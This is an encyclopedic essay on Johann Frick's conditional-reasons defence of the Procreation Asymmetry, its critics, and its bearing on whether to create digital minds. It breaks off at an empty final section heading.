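# Frick's conditional reasons view and the ethics of creating digital minds

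## The puzzle about creating happy and miserable lives

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many. Most of its examples concern parents deciding whether to have a child, or governments whose policies change later generations. The same questions arise for anyone who could create a new mind on a computer. Suppose a developer could create such a mind and knew that its life would be good. Would that be a reason to create it? If its life would be bad, would that be a reason not to?

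In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), the philosopher Johann Frick defends a theory on which the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. The article grew out of the first chapter of Frick's Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). The examples in that chapter are about human children, so applying the theory to computers is an inference from Frick's principles.

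A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has experiences or interests that matter morally for its own sake. Nobody knows whether there will be any. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI and policy specialists, professional forecasters, philosophers and other academics. They used a narrower definition that required a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. The median estimates that one would be created by a given year were 4.5% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

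These figures are probably too high. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample likely overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Answers also varied by profession, with a median for 2040 of about 50% among digital-minds researchers and among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and scientists, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, with a slight lean towards positive, so a developer might face either of the two questions.

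### Two claims about procreation

A life is worth living if its good elements outweigh its bad ones for the one who lives it. Writers in this field call such a life "happy" and its opposite "miserable", whatever their theory of well-being. According to the Procreation Asymmetry, the fact that a life would be miserable is a strong moral reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be happy is no moral reason to create it.

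Both claims are about the life taken by itself. Under the Asymmetry, a couple can still have plenty of other reasons to have a child, including their own wish for one, and they are free to have the child. The claims can also apply to nonhumans, because *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* uses "person" for any individual with significant moral status.

The idea goes back to Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), a reply to the stock objection that utilitarians must produce as many children as possible so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson argued that the classical utilitarian aim is for everyone to be as happy as possible, which amounts to saying that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A duty of this form ("for every x, if x is F, do G for x") is met if one does G for every F or if there are no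 Fs, and broken only if some F exists and goes without G. A childless couple therefore breaks no duty to make their children happy, but a couple who knowingly have a miserable child do break the duty to prevent suffering, because they could have prevented that child's suffering.

Narveson's argument depends a lot on which duties one starts from. He noticed that if there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would break it whenever they had a child who foreseeably fell short of that. He responded by denying that there is such a duty.

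McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the pair of claims "the Asymmetry" and pointed out a problem with Narveson's position. Narveson held that conception cannot make the child better or worse off, which fits the claim about happy lives but removes the obvious ground for the claim about miserable ones. McMahan's wording allowed for a relatively weak reason to create a happy person. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, now accepts that there is such a reason, and that it is weaker than the reason not to create someone equally badly off.

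Researchers disagree about how many people share the stronger intuition. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it intuitive. Broome points out that when we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people whose lives we save but ignore their descendants, whose total well-being would be far greater. But Dean Spears reported in 2020 that nearly three-quarters of participants in an experiment saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. In *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, Aaron (2022) objects that confounding factors invalidate the study, in which case it is not evidence for or against the intuition.

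### The case for totalism

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater its total well-being, whether the well-being goes to existing or to new beings. Misery subtracts from the total. A totalist utilitarian thinks the reason to add ten units of well-being to the life of somebody alive today is as strong as the reason to create a new life containing ten units. On this view, the developer has a reason to create the happy digital mind, and a stronger one the happier it would be.

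Frick's dissertation sets out two challenges that any defender of the Asymmetry has to meet, and these challenges make a good case against it. Frick does not claim to have a conclusive argument against totalism.

Frick calls one objection the Objection from Benefit. We have moral reasons to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives so that they can live longer. Someone who is created and has a happy life gets all of her good years, not just the later ones. So if we have a reason to give an existing person more good years, the objection goes, we should also have a reason to create someone who will have a happy life.

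A life can be good for the person who has it without being better for her than never existing. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, uses this distinction to show that the objection survives the reply that nobody benefits from coming into existence. The reply relies on the fact that "better for" is a comparison. If existing were better for Ann than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for Ann, but there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. McMahan accepts this, but holds that a life is good for a person when its intrinsically good elements more than make up for the bad. He calls such goods existential benefits, in contrast with the ordinary benefits that go to people who exist anyway. Suppose one can give a person, P, a good life of 80 years, give P a good life of 60 years, or create nobody. Either life would be good for P,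 and the longer one would be better for P than the shorter, but neither would be better for P than never existing.

Frick agrees that existential benefits make sense. So the dispute is over whether they give anyone a reason to act.

According to the Objection from Symmetry, if the badness of a miserable life is a reason against creating it, the goodness of a happy life should be a reason in favor. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines a choice about whether to create Sam, whose fifty years of life would be full of suffering. Never existing would not have been better for Sam, since there would have been no Sam. Still, the life would be bad for him, and defenders of the Asymmetry agree that this is a reason against creating him. Parfit thought it indefensible to treat harms as intrinsic and benefits as essentially comparative.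 In his view, we could at most say that our reasons not to harm are stronger than our reasons to benefit, which is a difference of degree. This rules out the defense of the Asymmetry that denies existential benefits altogether, but not one that grants the benefit and denies that it gives us a reason to create someone.

The idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them doesn't solve the puzzle either. As Frick points out, it might make all benefits weigh less than harms, but it can't explain why we have a reason to benefit an existing person and no reason to give someone the benefit of existence.

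McMahan (2009) raised a further difficulty in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*. Every life contains some pain. If the pains in a possible life counted against creating it and the pleasures did not count at all, there would be a reason against having any child, however happy. To avoid this, defenders of the Asymmetry must let the pleasures cancel the pains, but they must also hold that any pleasure left over counts for nothing. McMahan called this combination ad hoc and admitted that he did not know how to justify it.

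Totalism has a well-known problem of its own, the Repugnant Conclusion. Compare a world of a billion people, each with a well-being of 100, with a world of 200 billion people, each with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Total well-being is 100 billion in the first world and 200 billion in the second, so the second is better according to totalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that most moral philosophers still follow Parfit in finding this repugnant, though some deny that it is, and others argue that nearly every credible theory has some version of it. Rival theories have problems too. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a series of proofs that, for certain sets of attractive conditions, no ranking of populations can satisfy them all. A repugnant implication therefore counts against totalism, but it can't be decisive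 until there is a better theory to replace it.

### The Non-Identity Problem

Two cases that Frick compares make it hard to find something better. In the first, a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either X, who would be moderately happy, or a different child, Y, who would be very happy. Choosing Y is easy and requires no sacrifice from her. In the second, a woman is already pregnant with X, and a simple procedure with no downsides would make X's life very happy instead of moderately happy.

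Skipping the procedure would be worse for the pregnant woman's child, X, but if the other woman has X instead of Y, that is worse for nobody, because X gets a life worth living and could not have had Y's life, and Y never exists. Yet almost everyone judges that she has a strong reason to have Y, and Frick thinks this reason is comparable in strength to the pregnant woman's reason for having the procedure. The Non-Identity Problem is the puzzle of why it seems wrong to create a less happy person instead of a different, happier one, when nobody ends up worse off.

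The puzzle also applies beyond family planning. Who is born depends on the timing of conception, and large policies change that timing throughout the population. Parfit gives the example of a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming and so greatly lowers the quality of life centuries later. The people who have this lower quality of life would never have existed under a cleaner policy.

Parfit has a good argument that the woman who chooses X could not have wronged X without making X worse off. Any child Sarah has will have a disease that kills them at forty, after a life well worth living. Clare can have a child with that disease now, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, so her choice must be wrong because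 of the other child she could have had.

Totalists have no difficulty here, since Y's life adds more to total wellbeing than X's. Parfit answered that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited other people. Like totalism, this answer counts existential benefits as making outcomes better, so it is hard to reconcile with the Asymmetry.

Defenders of the Asymmetry face a problem when the options are having no child, having X, or having Y. On their view, there is no reason to create either X or Y rather than nobody. If "no reason either way" meant that two options are equally good, then having X and having Y would each be as good as having no child, and therefore as good as each other. But there is a strong reason to have Y rather than X.

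### Restricting whose well-being counts

Several philosophers have tried to escape totalism by leaving some people's well-being out of the sum. Frick examines three ways of doing it.

Presentists count only people who exist at the time of the choice. David Heyd, for example, gave moral standing only to the generation deciding whether to have children. On this view, the fact that a child would be happy is no reason to create it, as the Asymmetry requires. But the view also implies that a child's future misery is no reason against creating it, and that the woman choosing between X and Y has no reason, for either child's sake, to choose Y.

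Actualists count only people who ever live, given what we in fact do. This captures both claims of the Asymmetry. A miserable child, once created, is an actual person for whom the act was bad, while a happy child whom nobody creates is never actual and has no complaint. But actualism makes the rightness of an act depend on whether one performs it. Frick imagines having to create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J seems less bad. But if one creates J, only J's suffering counts, so one should have created K, and if one creates K, one should have created J for the same reason. Actualism also can't explain what is wrong with the woman's choice to have X, because Y never becomes actual and X has no grounds for complaint.

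Necessitarians count only the welfare of people who will exist whatever we choose. The plain version of this view leaves out the miserable child, whose existence depends on the choice. Ben Bradley has discussed, without endorsing, an asymmetrical version that avoids this problem. It adds up the positive welfare of the people who will exist whatever we choose, then subtracts all the negative welfare that the act produces, no matter who suffers it. Misery therefore counts against creating a life, but happiness does not count for it. However, X's and Y's existence both depend on the woman's choice, so on this version Y's greater happiness gives her no reason to prefer Y.

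Frick argues that all three views change the totalist's account of whose well-being matters but keep its assumption about how well-being matters. A better theory must explain why misery counts against creating a life when happiness does not count in favor, while granting that existence can be good for the one who exists. It must allow the pleasures in a life to make up for the pains. It must also imply that the woman has a strong reason to have Y rather than X, even though Y's happiness gave her no reason to have a child at all.

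## How Frick makes reasons to benefit depend on existence

Frick wants to give up the assumption that well-being is something to promote. To promote a value is to make sure that as much of it exists as possible. The philosopher G. E. Moore took this view of everything good. He asked which things ought to exist for their own sake, and held that the right action is the one that leaves the most good in the world. Philosophers call such theories teleological, and on them our moral reasons are state-regarding, meaning that they are reasons to bring about a state of affairs because it is valuable.

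If we should promote a value, it makes no deep difference whether we increase it among people who already exist or by creating new ones. Frick's dissertation calls this the Transfer Thesis, which says that if there is reason to increase a value among those who exist and could have it, there is also reason to increase it by creating others who would have it. Applied to well-being, the thesis leads directly to the totalist view of procreation.

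Frick thinks this picture misunderstands how people matter. We can promote something abstract, such as wisdom, because there can be more or less of it, but it makes no sense to promote a particular person. So a theory on which promotion is the only proper response to value has no room for attitudes towards individuals, like love and respect. It treats people as containers for well-being, each replaceable by any other with the same contents. Promoting happy lives instead of well-being would not help, because each happy person would still be a replaceable means to having as many happy lives as possible.

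### Justice and promises

The Transfer Thesis looks even worse for other values. If justice were something to promote, we would have a reason to create people just so that they could treat one another justly. No society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more people who treat one another justly. Frick finds this absurd. On his view, the demands of justice come from other people, who can ask us to arrange our institutions in ways that we can justify to them, so there is no demand if there are no such people. Frick makes the same point about liberty, equality, honesty, gratitude, health and several other values. We have strong reasons to make people free and equal, but not to create extra people so that they can be free and equal too.

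Promising is a closer parallel to procreation because it has a similar asymmetry. We have a reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but the fact that we could keep a promise is no reason to make it. On Frick's explanation, a promise gives someone a claim-right, which is a right to have the promisor do what she promised. The reason to keep the promise depends on someone holding that right, so it can't also be a reason to give someone the right. We might have other reasons to make a promise, such as wanting to prove that we are trustworthy.

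Frick calls a reason bearer-dependent if it holds only on condition that the being it concerns exists. (The 2020 article uses the term "bearer-regarding".) The theory's central claim is that all our moral reasons to benefit people are bearer-dependent.

### Why the absence of a happy person is no moral concern

Frick's argument starts from two claims. Claim 1 is that "it matters that people have well-being just if, and because, people matter." Frick distinguishes two senses of "matter" here. If it matters *that* something is the case, there are reasons to bring it about or to be in favor of it. If a *person* matters, her interests, rights and claims give us reasons to treat her in some ways and not others. According to Claim 1, people's well-being matters in the first sense because people matter in the second. In Frick's view, totalism gets this backwards by treating people as important for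 what they add to total well-being.

Claim 2 is that a person matters if and only if, and because, she has moral status, which she has in virtue of some of her properties. Philosophers disagree about which properties these are. Frick thinks that a person has moral status because things can go well or badly for her and because she can have reasons and choose ends, but the argument doesn't depend on this view.

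Now take a possible person, S, and a possible world, w, and suppose that S is not happy in w. This could be true because S exists in w and is unhappy, or because S doesn't exist in w at all. Frick then argues as follows:

1. The fact that S is not happy in w is of moral concern only if S's well-being matters.
2. By Claim 1, S's well-being matters only if S matters.
3. By Claim 2, S matters only if S has properties that give her moral status.
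4. S has properties in w only if S exists in w.
5. So the fact that S is not happy in w is of moral concern only if S exists in w.

So if we decide not to create S, the happiness she would have had is of no moral concern. But if her happiness had been a reason to create her, our failure to act on that reason would have been of moral concern. Frick concludes that there was no such reason, which is the second half of the Procreation Asymmetry.

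Frick also answers the Objection from Benefit this way. A reason to benefit someone depends on her existence. Someone whose life we could save already exists, so we have a reason to save her. When the benefit would be existence itself, the condition is met only if we choose to create her.

Frick's argument might seem to imply that a child's future misery is no reason not to create her, since she won't exist if we don't. The critical essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* quotes a footnote from the 2020 article in which Frick responds by distinguishing the reasons we have *in* a world from reasons *against* a world. Facts about S can count against a world only if S exists in that world. S's misery can therefore count against a world where she is miserable, and we can have this reason even if we act on it and she never exists. But the loss of her happiness can't count against a world that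 doesn't contain her. Critics say the distinction introduces a second asymmetry, which Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider unexplained.

### Normative standards

Frick uses the idea of a normative standard to explain both halves of the Asymmetry in one account. A normative standard is a test that applies only to outcomes that contain its ground, meaning whatever gives the test its force. We have reason to avoid outcomes that fail the test, but no reason to bring about an outcome just because it would pass.

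Suppose you are deciding whether to promise a neighbor that you will walk her dog tomorrow. The standard applies only if you promise, which gives her a claim on you. You then meet the standard by walking the dog and fail it by not doing so. If you know you won't be able to walk the dog, you have a reason not to promise, but being free tomorrow gives you no reason to promise. Frick requires the ground to exist at some time in the outcome, though not necessarily at the time of acting, because we can have reasons to keep promises to people who have since died.

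Some standards concern our own interests rather than morality. For example, you need a working oxygen mask if you climb Mount Everest, but not if you stay in the lowlands. A broken mask is a reason not to climb, but a working mask is not a reason to climb.

In the case of procreation, the ground is the new person. If one creates S, a standard of S's well-being applies, and one meets it if S's life is at least worth living. The three cases have the same structure:

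| Case | Standard met | Standard failed | Standard does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | You promise and walk the dog | You promise and don't walk the dog | You make no promise |
| Everest | You climb with a working mask | You climb without one | You don't climb |
| Procreation | S exists and has a life worth living | S exists and has a miserable life | S never exists |

In each case there is a reason to avoid failing the standard, but no reason to prefer meeting it to not being subject to it.

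Frick acknowledges that the notion of a normative standard is asymmetrical by definition, so defending the Asymmetry just by calling well-being a normative standard would beg the question. He therefore needs the argument from Claims 1 and 2 to show independently that we have no reason to create happy people.

### The Threshold Requirement

Frick then translates normative standards into conditional reasons, which philosophers already had. These come in two forms:

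- Narrow scope: If I do p, I have reason to do q.
- Wide scope: I have reason to (if I do p, do q).

Frick's Threshold Requirement has wide scope: I have a moral reason to (if I create a person, make that person's life at least worth living). I have this reason whether or not I create anyone, and it is a reason to make the whole conditional true. If the requirement had narrow scope, I would get a reason to make a person's life worth living only when I created that person.

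As with Narveson's conditional duty, I can comply with Frick's conditional reason by creating nobody, and I fail only if I create someone whose life is not worth living. Aaron (2022) explains in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* that the asymmetry arises because there are several ways to make a conditional true and only one way to make it false.

On the narrow-scope version, if I create a person, I have a reason to make her life at least worth living. Frick gives two objections, both about children with a severe congenital disease such as Tay-Sachs, whose lives nobody could make worth living. First, if I create such a child, I have a reason to do something impossible. Some philosophers deny that there can be such reasons, though Frick takes no side. The second objection, which Frick finds decisive, is that all my reasons concerning the child's well-being would begin only once it is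 the case that I create her, so none of them could be a reason not to create her.

### Two rules for getting from a conditional to an act

The wide-scope version also has a problem. It gives me a reason to make a conditional true, but the Asymmetry is about whether to create a particular child, so we need to explain how the reason bears on this choice.

Most philosophers think we can't infer a reason to do q from a reason to (if p, do q) just by adding that p is true. Frick illustrates this with necessity. Necessarily, if a glass has water in it, it has something in it. But if this glass has water in it, it doesn't follow that it *necessarily* has something in it, because it could have been empty. Reasons seem to work similarly. Many philosophers think we have reason to (if we have a goal, take the means necessary to achieve it). If we could infer a reason to take the means just by adding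 that someone has the goal, a man who intends to poison his brother would have a reason to buy poison.

Frick's solution, which follows a 1975 article by Patricia Greenspan, is to allow the inference only when the agent can no longer change the relevant fact. Frick writes U(p) to mean that p is unalterable by the agent at the time of action. Frick gives the rules mostly in words. If R stands for "I have reason to make it the case that", they are:

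- Rule 1: From R(p→q) and U(p), infer R(q). If I have reason to (if I do p, do q), and I can't avoid doing p, then I have reason to do q.
- Rule 2: From R(p→q) and U(not-q), infer R(not-p). If I have reason to (if I do p, do q), and I can't do q, then I have reason not to do p.

Restrictions like this are familiar in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which the condition for q must be settled before we can infer that q is obligatory.

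Once you have promised to walk the dog, you can't change the fact that you promised, so Rule 1 gives you a reason to walk it. If you can't avoid being in another country tomorrow, Rule 2 gives you a reason not to promise to walk the dog then. Rule 1 gives the poisoner no reason to buy poison, because while he can still decide whether to buy it, he can also give up his plan.

For procreation, let p be "I create this child" and q be "I ensure that this child's life is at least worth living". The Threshold Requirement is then R(p→q).

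Suppose first that the child's life would inevitably be miserable. Then q is false whatever I do, since the child will have either a miserable life or no life. So U(not-q) holds, and by Rule 2 I have a reason not to create the child, which is the first half of the Asymmetry. This reason is unconditional, meaning I have it whether or not I create her.

If I could give the child a happy life, q is within my power, so Rule 2 doesn't apply. Rule 1 doesn't apply either, because I haven't yet created her. The Threshold Requirement therefore gives me no reason to create her. Her happiness might still give me a reason in some other way, and Frick needs the argument from Claims 1 and 2 to rule that out. Once I have created her, p is unalterable, and Rule 1 gives me a reason to make her life at least worth living.

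Frick answers the Objection from Symmetry by arguing that the same conditional reason applies whether the child would be happy or miserable, but that it bears on whether to create her only if she would be miserable.

### Choosing between good lives

The Threshold Requirement alone does not explain why the pregnant woman in the previous section should have the procedure that would make her child happier. Her child's life would be worth living with or without the procedure, so she would meet the requirement either way.

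Frick responds that one can meet a standard to different degrees. If you promise to pick someone up from the station at noon and arrive slightly late, you may have kept your promise well enough, but you would have kept it better by being on time. A climber might manage on Everest with an oxygen mask like Edmund Hillary's from 1953, but if she also has a modern one, she has a reason to take that instead. Having the modern mask still gives her no reason to climb. Unlike a promise, which one can keep completely, the standard of well-being has no upper limit, since we can always imagine a happier life.

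The climber's reason is contrastive. It is a reason to take one mask rather than the other, not to take either up a mountain. Frick's Maximization Requirement has the same form. When I can create the same person with either of two lives worth living, I have a contrastive reason to give her the better one if I create her at all. There is always some reason to make her happier, however happy she would be. But Frick allows that this reason may weaken as her life gets better, and other considerations can outweigh it.

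This explains why the pregnant woman should have the procedure, but not why the other woman should have Y, the happier child, instead of X. Frick adds the Selection Requirement to explain the second choice. If I am going to create one of two different people, both of whom would have lives worth living, I have a contrastive reason to create the one whose life would be better.

X's well-being and Y's well-being are separate standards, because each is grounded in a different person. To compare them, Frick needs the further principle that when two outcomes fall under different standards of the same kind, and all else is equal, there is a contrastive reason to choose the outcome that meets its standard to the higher degree. Suppose you could make a promise to A that you would keep well enough, or the same kind of promise to B that you would keep perfectly. Frick thinks you have a reason to make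 the promise to B rather than to A, even if you have no reason to promise anything to anyone.

Aaron describes another example, from the 2020 article. An employer can hire one of two people for the same money, but one of them lives in a country where high income tax would take most of the wages. Either would take home adequate pay. Frick holds that the employer ought to hire the one who would take home more, even if both choices would do the same amount of good overall. Yet that the pay would be adequate is no reason to hire anybody.

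Since X's and Y's standards are different, Frick needs to explain why it matters that Y's would be met to a higher degree. He argues that if we create a person, we have reason, for her own sake, to want her life to go as well as possible in absolute terms, not just as well as it could in practice. Suppose a child has a congenital illness that makes her life mediocre, though still worth living. We have reason to regret this for her sake even if she could never have had a better life. By having Y rather than X, the woman brings the world closer to how she would have reason to want it to be if she has a child.

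Frick therefore thinks that the woman has a reason to have Y rather than X, but no reason to have Y rather than no child. By contrast, if she could give a large benefit to one existing person or a small benefit to another, she would have a reason to give the large one rather than the small one, and also a reason to give either rather than neither. This also answers the puzzle about three options. Having no reason to prefer Y to no child doesn't mean that the two are equally good, so it doesn't follow that X and Y are equally good.

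Frick also holds that a creator who meets the Threshold Requirement and the Maximization Requirement doesn't wrong her child by creating him. If the woman has X when she could have had Y, she acts against a strong moral reason, but she doesn't wrong X, for much the same reason that Clare doesn't wrong her child in Parfit's example. The pregnant woman who skips the procedure does wrong her child, and Frick notes that this arguably makes her reason to have the procedure stronger than the other woman's reason to have Y instead of X.

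## Whether the argument succeeds

Because the notion of a normative standard has the asymmetry built in, Frick's theory depends on the argument from Claims 1 and 2.

### Whether happiness can favor a world

In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accuses Frick of three errors. The most serious concerns this argument. Frick reasons that if S never exists, nobody has reason to regret the absence of her happiness, so her happiness was no reason to create her. Chappell replies that we can have reasons to want things as well as reasons to regret them.

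To show the gap, Chappell applies the argument to suffering. In a world without S, there is nobody for whose sake we could be glad that she isn't suffering. If that were decisive, we would have no reason to avoid creating miserable people. Frick avoids this conclusion by distinguishing reasons in a world from reasons against a world. But then, Chappell says, there could equally be reasons *for* a world in which S flourishes, since she exists in that world just as she exists in the one where she suffers.

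Bykvist and Campbell reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 2021 preprint of their article. The reason not to create a miserable child must hold whether or not one creates her. Otherwise, one would have the reason only if one acted against it, which is the kind of problem Frick finds in actualism. So a reason can concern a particular person, as this one does, without depending on her existence. Bykvist and Campbell think Frick must also explain why reasons to give people well-being depend on their existence when reasons to spare them misery do not. Without that explanation, they argue, the theory only reaffirms the Asymmetry.

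Aaron finds the same problem in the phrase "for her sake". If acting for someone's sake just means doing what would be good for her, one can create a happy person for her sake. If it requires that she already exist, one can't avoid creating a miserable person for her sake either.

The best reply, constructed from Frick's principles, appeals to what happens when we ignore a reason. If I ignore the reason not to create a miserable child, there will be a child for whose sake I should regret it, but if I ignore a supposed reason to create a happy child, nobody will exist for whose sake I could regret it. So if ignoring a reason to benefit people must always give us something to regret for someone's sake, only misery can bear on whether to create a person.

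The argument is coherent, but a totalist need not accept its premise. Chappell thinks that respecting people's value includes wanting them to have good lives, and that Frick's view treats people as having only a moral downside. If Chappell is right, failing to create a happy person could be a mistake even though there is nobody for whose sake we could regret it. The argument may therefore help someone who already finds the Asymmetry plausible make sense of it, but it doesn't refute totalism.

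Chappell also objects that Frick conflates two ideas under the label "state-regarding": that we have reason to bring valuable things into existence, and that people matter only as replaceable contributors to a valuable total. A utilitarian can accept the first and reject the second by holding that each person's well-being is separately valuable. Frick can answer that the argument from Claims 1 and 2 doesn't rely on the complaint about replaceable people. But this kind of utilitarian can also accept Claim 1, that well-being matters because people matter, so the two sides can't be disagreeing about Claim 1.

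### What the conditional reason leaves open

Bykvist and Campbell agree that the Threshold Requirement and Rule 2 give us a reason not to create a child whose life would inevitably be miserable. But they suggest changing the requirement from a life worth living to a life that is at least neutral. A life whose good and bad elements exactly balance is not worth living, so the original requirement would count against creating it, which seems too strict.

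They find a bigger problem with the claim about happy children, because the Threshold Requirement allows for some other reason to create them. Frick can't answer this by saying that the Threshold Requirement is the only reason about well-being that applies to procreation, because the Maximization and Selection Requirements apply too. He has to rely on Claims 1 and 2 instead, so the rules don't support the theory where critics find it weakest.

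Bykvist and Campbell also point out that having a happy child and having no child both make the conditional true, so both comply with a strong moral reason. They compare this to choosing between two blissful futures, whereas the original intuition was that nothing about the child's happiness favors having her. They propose a contrastive version, in which the reason is to make the conditional true rather than false. If the only options are a happy child and no child, neither makes it false, so the reason doesn't apply. Some other reason might still favor having the child.

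Frick's principles suggest this repair is unnecessary. A reason to make a conditional true need not be a reason for every way of making it true. For example, if I have promised nothing, staying in bed complies with my reason to keep any promise I make, but that gives me no reason to stay in bed.

Aaron notices a gap in Rule 2, which applies only if the child's misery is unalterable. It doesn't cover parents who could give a child a good life but foreseeably won't. Frick can say that these parents would violate the Threshold Requirement by having the child and neglecting her, but the rules don't give them a separate reason not to have her.

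A deeper objection of Aaron's is that we could write down a conditional reason with the opposite effect: a reason to make it *false* that (if I create a person, I don't make her happy). The only way to make a conditional false is to make its first part true and its second part false, so acting on this reason means creating someone and making her happy. If p is "I create this person" and q is "I make her life worth living", the two reasons are:

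- Frick's: R(p→q), which is equivalent to R(not(p and not-q)).
- Aaron's: R(not(p→not-q)), which is equivalent to R(p and q).

Frick could object that Aaron's reason isn't conditional in the relevant sense, because we can't comply with it by creating nobody. That is true, but it only describes how the two reasons differ. Someone who thinks we have both reasons can accept Frick's logic and still reject the Asymmetry.

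### Regret and the happier child

Chappell's remaining objection is about the Selection Requirement, which compares how well two possible people's lives would meet their separate standards. Suppose B has a severe congenital condition and could not have existed without it. B's life would be good, and as good as it could be. C's life would be much better than B's, but not quite as good as it could be. If we measure each life against its own maximum, we should create B. Chappell adds that, by the same measure, we should prefer worms at 100% of their small capacity for well-being to people at 99% of theirs.

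Frick can avoid this result because he measures well-being in absolute terms. But Chappell doubts that an absolute scale suits a theory about regret. A happy chicken's life lacks the richness of a human life, yet we have no reason to regret this for the chicken's sake.

Bykvist and Campbell raise a related worry. Suppose we would have reason to regret, for a person's sake, that she isn't even happier, but would have nothing to regret if we never created her. Then we seem to have a reason not to create her, even if her life would be wonderful. Frick could reply that this regret bears only on which life to create, not on whether to create one. This fits the idea of a contrastive reason, but it comes close to stipulating the answer. If we start instead from reasons to be glad about good lives, we can easily explain why we should create the happier of two people, but we also seem to have a reason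 to create a happy person rather than nobody.

In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, Aaron (2023) proposes instead that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. The bad includes the misfortune of unfulfilled potential, which Aaron measures against how well lives of that kind can go. A human who dies at thirty after a good life suffers more of this misfortune than one who has a much better life and dies at seventy, so we have a reason to create the second person rather than the first.

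Further problems arise when there are more than two options. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discuss a case by Jacob Ross, in which the numbers are levels of well-being:

| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Never exists |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose we try to minimize total harm, measuring each person's harm by how far they fall short of the best they could have had. The harm is 9 in Option 1, 990 in Option 2 (because Bob could have had 1,000) and 2,010 in Option 3. We would have to choose Option 1, although Option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life.

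Frick's contrastive reasons seem to handle this case better. Bob's shortfall in Option 2 is a reason to prefer Option 3, not a reason to prefer leaving him out. Anne's well-being favors Option 2 over Option 1, and her huge loss in Option 3 outweighs Bob's gain.

Campbell and Kaczmarek prove a general result about theories on which an act is permissible if it harms nobody, setting aside choices between creating different people. Every such theory has at least one of four bad implications: it faces a worse version of the problem in Ross's case, it permits creating only miserable people when one could create only happy ones, it permits allowing unlimited harm, or it makes every option wrong in some situations. They intend the result to cover Frick's view. But Frick's requirements state pro tanto reasons, so whether the result applies depends on how these reasons determine what is permissible.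 If an act is permissible whenever no such reason counts against it, Frick has to accept at least one of the four implications.

### Whether promising is a good parallel

Frick uses promises to show that the Asymmetry is not peculiar to procreation. Aaron objects that a totalist can explain the case of promises too. Suppose you plan to bring a friend some cookies. Your friend gets the same cookies whether you promise them or just turn up with them, so making and keeping the promise adds nothing of value, but breaking it would disappoint your friend and damage trust. Someone who wants to promote the good and prevent the bad would therefore avoid making promises she would break, and would see no point in making promises just to keep them. She would have a reason to make a promise that did some good, such as by cheering up a friend who is having a terrible morning. Creating a happy life is not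 parallel to making a promise just to keep it, because a happy life is good for the one who lives it.

One reply is that a happy life can be good for someone without making the world better overall. Aaron thinks this leaves a similar puzzle, because we would then need to explain why a miserable life makes the world worse.

Aaron makes similar objections to Frick's argument about justice. Perhaps acting justly only avoids injustice and adds nothing good. Or perhaps justice matters only because it is good for people. In that case, the claim that we have no reason to create just people is an instance of the claim in dispute, so it isn't independent evidence for it. The case of justice may also lack the contrast between existing and new people. We have a reason to extend happy people's lives so that they can have more happy years, but arguably no reason to extend just people's lives merely so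 that they can keep treating one another justly.

The example of the two employees was supposed to support the Selection Requirement. Aaron makes it more precise. One freelance designer would earn $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000, both clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's. Everything else costs the same, so hiring either would do the same amount of good. Aaron reports that people then think it doesn't matter which one you hire, although Frick's principle seems to favor the designer with the higher pay.

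Frick could answer that adequate pay depends on what a wage can buy, so the designers are equally well paid. But if better pay always means a greater benefit, the example can't show that meeting a standard to a higher degree matters apart from the good it does, and Frick would need another example.

Li's *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* gives parallels that a totalist may find harder to explain. Mary is considering an addictive drug that would make her want more every morning. If she couldn't get more, that would be a reason not to try it, even if the unsatisfied desire wouldn't feel unpleasant. But a dealer's offer of a free lifetime supply would be no reason to try it. Li argues that beliefs work similarly. If a book would give you a false belief about the weight of a cloud, that is a reason not to read it, but the fact that it would give you a true one is no reason to read it.

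These cases help only if satisfying a new desire, or having a new true belief, is good in itself. Aaron doubts this about desires, using the example of making someone want you to scratch her nose and then scratching it. In any case, Li's parallels support the Asymmetry more than they support Frick's explanation of it. As Li points out, that explanation relies on the fact that people matter, and desires and beliefs don't matter in the way people do.

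### What survey participants think

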